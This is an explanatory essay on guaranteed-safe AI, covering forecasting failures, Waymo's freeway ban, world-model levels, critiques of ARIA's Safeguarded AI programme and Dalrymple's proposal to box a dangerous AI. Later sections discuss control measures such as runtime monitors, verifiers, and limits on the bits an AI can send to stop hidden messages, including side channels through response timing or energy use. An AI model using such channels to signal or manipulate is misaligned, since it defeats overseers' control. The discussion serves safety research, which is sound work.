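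Forecasts of COVID-19 cases failed when they would have been most useful. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, covering one to four weeks ahead. Most beat a naive baseline, but as cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the teams' 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure less than half the time. A hospital that treated the top of such an interval as a safe upper limit would have expected cases to exceed it very rarely, but that could have happened in half of those weeks.

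COVID-19 deaths are easier to forecast than cases for much the same reason that the second of two tanks in series is easier to forecast than the first. People who die of the disease usually die weeks after catching it, so most deaths in the next fortnight will be among people who are already infected, many of them already in the case counts. Most cases a month from now will be among people who haven't caught it yet. The advantage comes mainly from the delay and would exist even if nobody changed their behaviour.

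Neither study measured how much of the failure to forecast cases was due to people's behaviour. Delta and Omicron were new variants, and a sudden rise in how easily a virus spreads is a biological change that would have upset forecasts even if everyone had kept the same habits. Testing also varied, with backlogs after holidays, so some of the turning points in the data came from changes in reporting. Behaviour probably mattered more at the peaks, where people who saw hospitals filling up stayed at home, some of them perhaps because of the forecasts. The comparison with deaths is also imperfect, because the study of deaths ended before Omicron arrived. The record shows that good short-term forecasts can fail at turning points, but only part of that failure is due to people's behaviour.

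### Driverless cars inside a boundary

Roads fall somewhere between plants and economies. Vehicles obey mechanics, and lanes and traffic laws limit what most drivers do, but every driver, cyclist and pedestrian makes their own decisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the longest driverless record. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, so its own is 82 per cent lower. It had about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

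Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison over about 50 million miles, using only crashes that a person would typically report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

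These cars do not drive in an open-ended environment, however. IIHS classes them as Level 4, which means they can drive without human supervision only under certain conditions. Level 5, driving under all conditions, doesn't exist yet. Engineers call the permitted conditions an operational design domain, which is roughly equivalent to a plant's operating envelope. Waymo picks the streets and can map them in detail beforehand. None of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so the cars don't have to handle it. Waymo expands the domain in stages, first with trials on closed courses and then with phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

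Keeping to city streets also limits speed, and so how fast the state can change. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 85 metres from 65 miles an hour. If its software can't handle a situation on a city street, the car can often just stop, which serves the same purpose as the trip on the tank. Stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

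Waymo had recently extended the boundary to include freeways. It had opened them to its cars in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. We can infer little about freeway driving from the 82 per cent figure, because it is based on a human benchmark that excludes freeways.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing repeated incursions into work zones, including similar incidents in May.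 Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

The crash statistics are compatible with the ban because a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate, however close it came. The regulator was judging what might happen next time, as an engineer does when a safety trip fails a test but nothing spills.

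A closure can also make a model out of date without warning. A crew with traffic cones can alter a road overnight, much as the contractor altered the tank by connecting a second pipe, and the map will be wrong by morning. Cars that share the same software may then all make the same mistake, whereas the failures of separate human drivers are mostly independent. Part of the remedy is to have crews report each closure before it begins, as a plant manager would require for changes to pipework. California's immediate remedy was simply to move the boundary back, and the cars kept working on city streets.

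### AI forecasters and events they don't control

AI systems have become good forecasters, and they may soon predict people well enough to make up for the missing laws. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI programs with professional forecasters on questions about coming events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer round, four of the professionals still ranked above every bot.

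Another benchmark supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells such people's forecasts, objects that AI forecasts rely on market prices and move whenever the market does. It also cites large leads for the professionals on Metaculus, but those had nearly vanished by the spring. The objection about market prices has more support. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it.

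Skill of this kind helps the purchasing agent guess whether a supplier will go bankrupt or a port will close, but it doesn't give the agent a bound on the effects of its own actions. *FutureEval Spring Results* quotes a typical Metaculus question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Someone else had chosen the question and defined the possible answers, and a contest bot's forecast didn't affect the number of deliveries. An agent about to send an email has to work out for itself which consequences to ask about, and it has no market prices to help it estimate how likely they are.

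Forecasting an event and predicting the effect of an action are different problems even when the data are the same. Suppose the firm's records show that suppliers who received a chasing email delivered late 30 per cent of the time, and the rest only 10 per cent. Staff had sent the emails because the orders were already in trouble. A forecaster can use this pattern, since a chasing email is a sign that a delivery is more likely to be late. An agent that concluded that the emails cause delays, and stopped sending them, might make deliveries even later. Grossman draws the same distinction between forecasts and counterfactuals. A contest can score a forecast once the event is over, but nobody observes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

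A good forecasting record also does not limit harm. If a bot gives each of a hundred disasters a 1 per cent chance and one of them happens, its forecasts were accurate, but the disaster still causes harm.

The firm could measure the effect of reminder emails by sending them to a random half of the suppliers with late orders, but it can't run such a trial on an action that might ruin the firm.

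## How proposals for guaranteed-safe AI deal with the difference

A firm that can't test an action by trying it has to predict the effects from a model, and some models are far more trustworthy than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The table applies their scale to the tank and the purchasing agent.

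| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | An agent that learned to buy by copying past orders |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside | A neural network that predicts suppliers' replies |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes models of cause and effect, which people test against models of their own | A program that proposes many theories of why deliveries run late, with a probability for each |
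| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full | A model of delivery delays that logistics experts have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The tank's balance equation, with a proven limit on the inflow |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Payment software that never pays an unlisted account, whatever messages arrive |

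Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model. At Level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down, while a Level 5 proof makes no assumptions because it holds in every possible world. Few useful claims can be proved to that standard. For example, it is impossible to prove at Level 5 that a tank never overflows, because in some possible worlds the inflow has no limit.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues place careful models of this kind at Level 4 or 5. They doubt that anyone can write such a model by hand for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. For those systems, they propose having AI do much of the modeling. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read, or a learning system could infer a probability distribution over many theories from data.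 These models would mostly reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly Level 4 if they passed further checks.

One AI system can also combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a developer might model the system's sensors at Level 5 but "will not be able to use that rigour" for social phenomena. They add that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

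The weakest level limits any guarantee that depends on it. Suppose the firm wants a proof that its production line won't run out of bearings next month. The chance that the stock sensors fail is at most one in a million, and the chance that the model of the supplier is wrong is at most one in a hundred. The proof can then limit the probability of running out to 1.0001 per cent. Perfect sensors would lower that limit only to 1 per cent. The guarantee about payments depends only on the software, so these errors don't affect it.

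### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She found two critiques especially substantive, including Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, which discussed the Mars lander. Dickson objects that any proof will concern only a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Ammann replies mainly by appealing to sound over-approximation, the reasoning behind the tank proof.

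Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs detailed and complete data on its starting state. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need this. The tank proof supports her, since it assumed that the water started low without assuming an exact level, such as 1.2 or 2.7 metres.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about viruses. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would take a molecular-level simulation of an entire human body. Ammann suggests a cruder test. Biologists would model how each protein that the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein could help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone, whatever the state of their body. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.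 It is sound only if biologists know all the ways a virus can enter a cell, and it doesn't cover DNA that does harm without infecting anyone, such as a gene for a toxin. Ammann accepts that the larger system of defences she would build around such a test is too hard for current technology.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would avoid modeling most of the biology. In a comment under Ammann's essay, he proposes that a biosafety board list safe DNA sequences and that synthesis machines provably make nothing else. The purchasing agent's list of approved accounts works the same way. The proof then covers only the machine, and the board's experts have to judge which sequences are safe.

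Dickson expects guarantees to last for short periods at best. Ammann replies that a short guarantee may be enough if something safe can take over when the guarantee expires. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system and a more conservative one serves as a backup. The verifier checks only that the next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the backup can still keep it safe, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

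In the 5-metre tank, for example, the backup is the shut-off valve, which can prevent an overflow from any level up to 4.5 metres. Suppose an AI controller chooses a new flow every 10 seconds, and the level can rise by at most half a metre in that time. If the level is 4 metres or lower, the controller may choose any flow, because the water can't pass 4.5 metres before the next check. Above 4 metres, the verifier approves only flows that keep the level within 4.5 metres, and hands control to the backup if the controller chooses any other flow. Although each check covers only the next 10 seconds, the tank won't overflow as long as the checks continue.

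The purchasing agent often cannot undo a mistake this way. If a low offer insults a supplier, the firm can hand the account to its most cautious buyer, but the supplier will still remember the offer. The harm may also come long after the step that caused it. A verifier that checked only the next day's effects would approve an email in March that led to a higher price in June.

Ammann's remaining protection is a runtime monitor, software that compares observations with what the model allows and switches to the backup when they disagree. In the first section's example, a monitor would have detected the effect of the second pipe that a contractor connected to the tank, because the extra water made the level rise 1.8 metres an hour faster than the model allowed. Even with a gauge that could be off by 10 centimetres at each reading, the monitor would be certain to detect the discrepancy after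 about 13 minutes, and the water took half an hour to pass 5 metres. But the pump couldn't keep up with both pipes, so the monitor would help only if someone could also shut one of them.

A monitor also has to warn the firm before the harm is done. A well-forged request to change bank details looks just like a genuine one, so the firm may observe nothing that contradicts its model until the real supplier calls to say it hasn't been paid.

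Dickson thinks the advocates are promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that proofs come in several strengths. One proof might show that two machines never run at the same time, and another that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough, so nobody knows how wrong the estimate is when the computer stops. The learning methods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for complex environments mainly have this weaker kind of proof.

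### Moving the problem into the model

The other critique is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs that make a program fail, and he attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Dalrymple paper. He likes formal verification, but thinks that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the main problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather list the threats and examine each one directly.

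Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model has the advantage of making them explicit. When the firm tried to prove that low offers were safe, the proof depended on whether suppliers take offence, so the firm learned which assumption to investigate, although writing the assumption down didn't make it more likely to be true.

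They also argue that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That seems right if "ensure" means "prove". But firms employ human buyers without being able to prove their honesty, and rely instead on references, audits and the threat of dismissal. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds's direct examination of threats may make an AI system safer even if nobody can prove that the system is safe.

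His second complaint, in a comment under Ammann's essay, is that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether the method is feasible, but explain why it matters by the need for rigorous guarantees on current and near-future AI in general.

Ammann largely agrees with him on feasibility. She recommends the method for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless some regularity, such as the law of large numbers, makes their individual choices unimportant.

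An electrical grid has that regularity for much of the time. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. The expected load is 20 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 megawatts, so the chance that it exceeds 21 megawatts is less than one in a million. The grid's operator can predict the load without knowing why people use their kettles. At half-time in a football match, though, the households no longer act independently and the calculation fails. The purchasing agent can't average at all when it depends on one supplier for a part.

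Ammann argues that narrow applications would still matter, because they could protect power grids, water supplies and software from attackers, including rogue AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but doesn't regard it as an AI safety programme in itself. They therefore disagree more about how much narrow applications would help than about what can be modelled.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Plant engineers would disagree, because they have to keep checking the assumptions behind their proofs. He is right, however, that such a guarantee is conditional. One commenter who works on these methods sees them as one imperfect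 layer of protection among several, and therefore considers "guaranteed-safe" a misnomer.

### Limiting what an AI can tell people

Ammann intends the method for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her essay therefore asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people may do anything is sound, but no useful guarantee can be proved from it, as the example of the thank-you email showed.

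Another commenter builds on Ammann's treatment of hidden messages. If an AI can choose among eight equally good designs for a machine part, its choice can carry three bits of information (2³ = 8), which it could use to signal to someone. Ammann would therefore require proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give or withhold the answer, which conveys one bit. The commenter also assumes that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits. Under that assumption, people are safe if they use the system no more than N times.

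This works like the pipe in the tank proof, because it limits what reaches a person instead of predicting how they will react. But an engineer can measure a pipe, while nobody knows N, as the commenter acknowledges. The commenter also points out that a thousand hostile bits in one minute may be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, and that the AI could send extra information through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses.

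The limit would be very tight for the purchasing agent. A 200-word email with four plausible choices for each word carries 400 bits, as much as 400 uses of the one-bit system. The firm could reduce this to three bits by making the agent choose among eight approved templates and having separate software fill in the order numbers. Ammann allows for a looser limit of this kind where a unique answer is impractical. The agent could confirm orders with templates, but it would need more freedom to negotiate.

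The number of bits also measures only how much the AI can choose. A one-bit choice can still do a lot of harm if it decides whether a fire alarm sounds.

### Whether a good planner implies a good model

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that adequate world models must be possible. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. So if AI systems can become dangerous in this way, sufficiently accurate models can be created.

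This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to predict at all, but it doesn't show that the planner's model would give a bound on harm.

A planner that watches the results of its actions can succeed with a poor model. The oil heater's controller reached its target even when its model overstated the valve's effect tenfold, because it corrected itself after each reading. A planner can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. But a safety proof must show that every attempt is harmless. If each attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of injuring a bystander, five attempts carry a risk of about 23 per cent, so a planner that almost always reaches its goal can still be quite unsafe.

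A planner also needs to predict only what matters to its plan. For example, a fraudster with one story that works on lonely people doesn't need to know how other people would respond to it or what his victims' families will do afterwards, but a verifier checking for harm has to account for both.

A planner can avoid situations it predicts badly, and a verifier could likewise reject any plan that enters them. This would restrict an AI to the most predictable parts of its environment, much as Waymo restricts its cars to certain streets. An opponent may still push the AI into less predictable parts, as adversarial Go programs did to KataGo.

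Even an accurate model may be in a form that nobody can check. If the planner's knowledge is spread through the weights of a neural network, it is at Level 1. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned the law of gravity, so even very accurate predictions can reveal little about the model behind them. People could ask the AI to write its knowledge down, and Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling greatly. But she wants human experts to stay in charge, because a fully automated modeller could introduce errors by mistake or on purpose.

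### How ARIA chose its domains

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has had to decide which parts of the world to model first. David Dalrymple, its first director, named several candidates in the programme's original 2024 thesis, including balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone signals. Most are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or manages a physical process.

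The thesis gave seven criteria for choosing an early application, and two of them describe a domain much like a physical plant. The domain should be "known in principle", meaning that the science is settled and what happens is not too hard to measure. It should also be "predictable in principle", so that small initial differences don't come to dominate later outcomes. Ideally, the difficulty would come from the number of moving parts. Other criteria included an existing controller to compare with and a need for high trust. None of the criteria covered whether people in the domain act strategically, as many people in a supply chain do.

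Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to international agreement. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he assumed that governments and companies expected the safe route to take 30 years and to yield 3 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. None of them would then want to cooperate. If the programme changed their expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, cooperating would become rational.

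In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research, which its account of the programme describes as part of a "strategic pivot". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities a dedicated team was supposed to develop, so such a team seemed much less valuable. He planned to broaden the programme's modelling and proof tools beyond cyber-physical control to include software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, because he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought and work on information technology produces results faster.

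Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, gave two reasons for the change in her new thesis. One was the speed of AI progress, which had led ARIA to move the £18 million to the tools. The other was that timely international agreement on the original plan had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Neither she nor Dalrymple said that attempts at world modelling had failed, and the change isn't evidence that they had.

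The programme now starts with cybersecurity, which Ammann considers urgent and promising. She cites an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs used to take too much labour to be practical for large systems, but AI may change that. Software also avoids many of the problems of open-ended environments because people wrote its rules and a verifier can read them exactly.

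Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems as the tools improve, in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. Her examples include industrial process control and water and wastewater operations. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts its total budget at £59 million and lists funding still open for cybersecurity. Some of the theory projects have closed, but others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world.

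For scientific modelling in fields such as macroeconomics, epidemiology and ecology, where evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that it may be better to check whether a model is consistent than whether it is correct. In an economic model with thousands of equations, a consistency check could usefully find that one part assumes inflation of 2 per cent and another part 6 per cent, or that households spend money that nobody receives. But the line that showed lower unemployment in return for higher inflation was consistent, and the policy based on it would still have failed. A consistent model can therefore inform a debate about policy, but it can't provide the bound that a gatekeeper would need before letting an AI act.

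### Dalrymple's case in 2026

After leaving ARIA, Dalrymple discussed the programme again in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He still thinks his original plan is technically feasible, but he no longer thinks governments and companies will agree to it. He mainly blames China's reported project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, because the project gives both sides a reason to race. He now expects rogue AI systems to exist, and hopes that well-behaved ones will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and defend against the rogue ones.

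The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised much the same concern as Hatfield-Dodds, that a world model merely moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple replied that science favours simple theories. A good engineering design, such as a computer chip, may have billions of parts, but the best scientific laws are short and keep working in untested situations. A proof that a design is safe might be far too long for anyone to follow, but people could still audit the scientific assumptions behind it. He thinks this might take many thousands of scientists, helped by AI.

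He also says a world model doesn't have to simulate everything. It can't forecast the weather 15 years ahead and doesn't need to, because it is meant for questions such as whether someone can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent.

Neural networks can help with such proofs without anyone having to trust them. Suppose a draining tank obeys dh/dt = −h, with the level h starting at 1 metre and time t in minutes. A network proposes the solution

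h = 1 − t + t²/2

for the first tenth of a minute. Anyone can put this into the equation and find that the two sides differ by t²/2, which is at most 0.005. It follows that the proposed level is never wrong by more than t³/6 metres, or about 0.17 millimetres at the end. The check doesn't depend on how the network found the formula.

The method works for the tank because the network's predictions can be checked against an equation. Dalrymple's case for simple laws is strong for the physics of infrastructure, and he names power grids, aerospace and the manufacture of biological medicines as systems the tools should be able to model. He also names supply chains, but his case is weaker there. Short laws describe trucks and warehouses, but no equally short and reliable law determines whether a supplier will honour a price, so a network's prediction about the supplier can't be checked in the same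 way.

The tools are unfinished. Dalrymple said the work on world modelling was still almost all theory. He expected a document of several hundred pages in September 2026 and useful software by the end of 2027, so Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration had not yet been met.

Dalrymple proposes getting useful work out of a dangerous AI by keeping it in a secure container and giving it only problems with one right answer. His example is the design of a protective mask. People would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, and then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was best. The AI would have to prove that its design was the best one, so it could not hide anything in the details.

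Dalrymple estimates that tasks which people could specify this completely produce about 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. This is the nearest thing to an answer to another question from the commenter who asked about human psychology, which was what share of valuable work such a restriction would leave. It is a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it in the interview. He acknowledged that it is far below what unrestricted AI could offer.

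Part of the purchasing agent's job would qualify. Given a list of parts and a set of written quotes, finding the cheapest combination that fills the order is a problem with a definite answer, and the firm can break ties by delivery date and then alphabetically. Finding suppliers, judging their excuses and bargaining over prices would not qualify. Even for the part that qualifies, the AI could prove that it had found the cheapest combination, but a chosen supplier could still go bankrupt before delivering.
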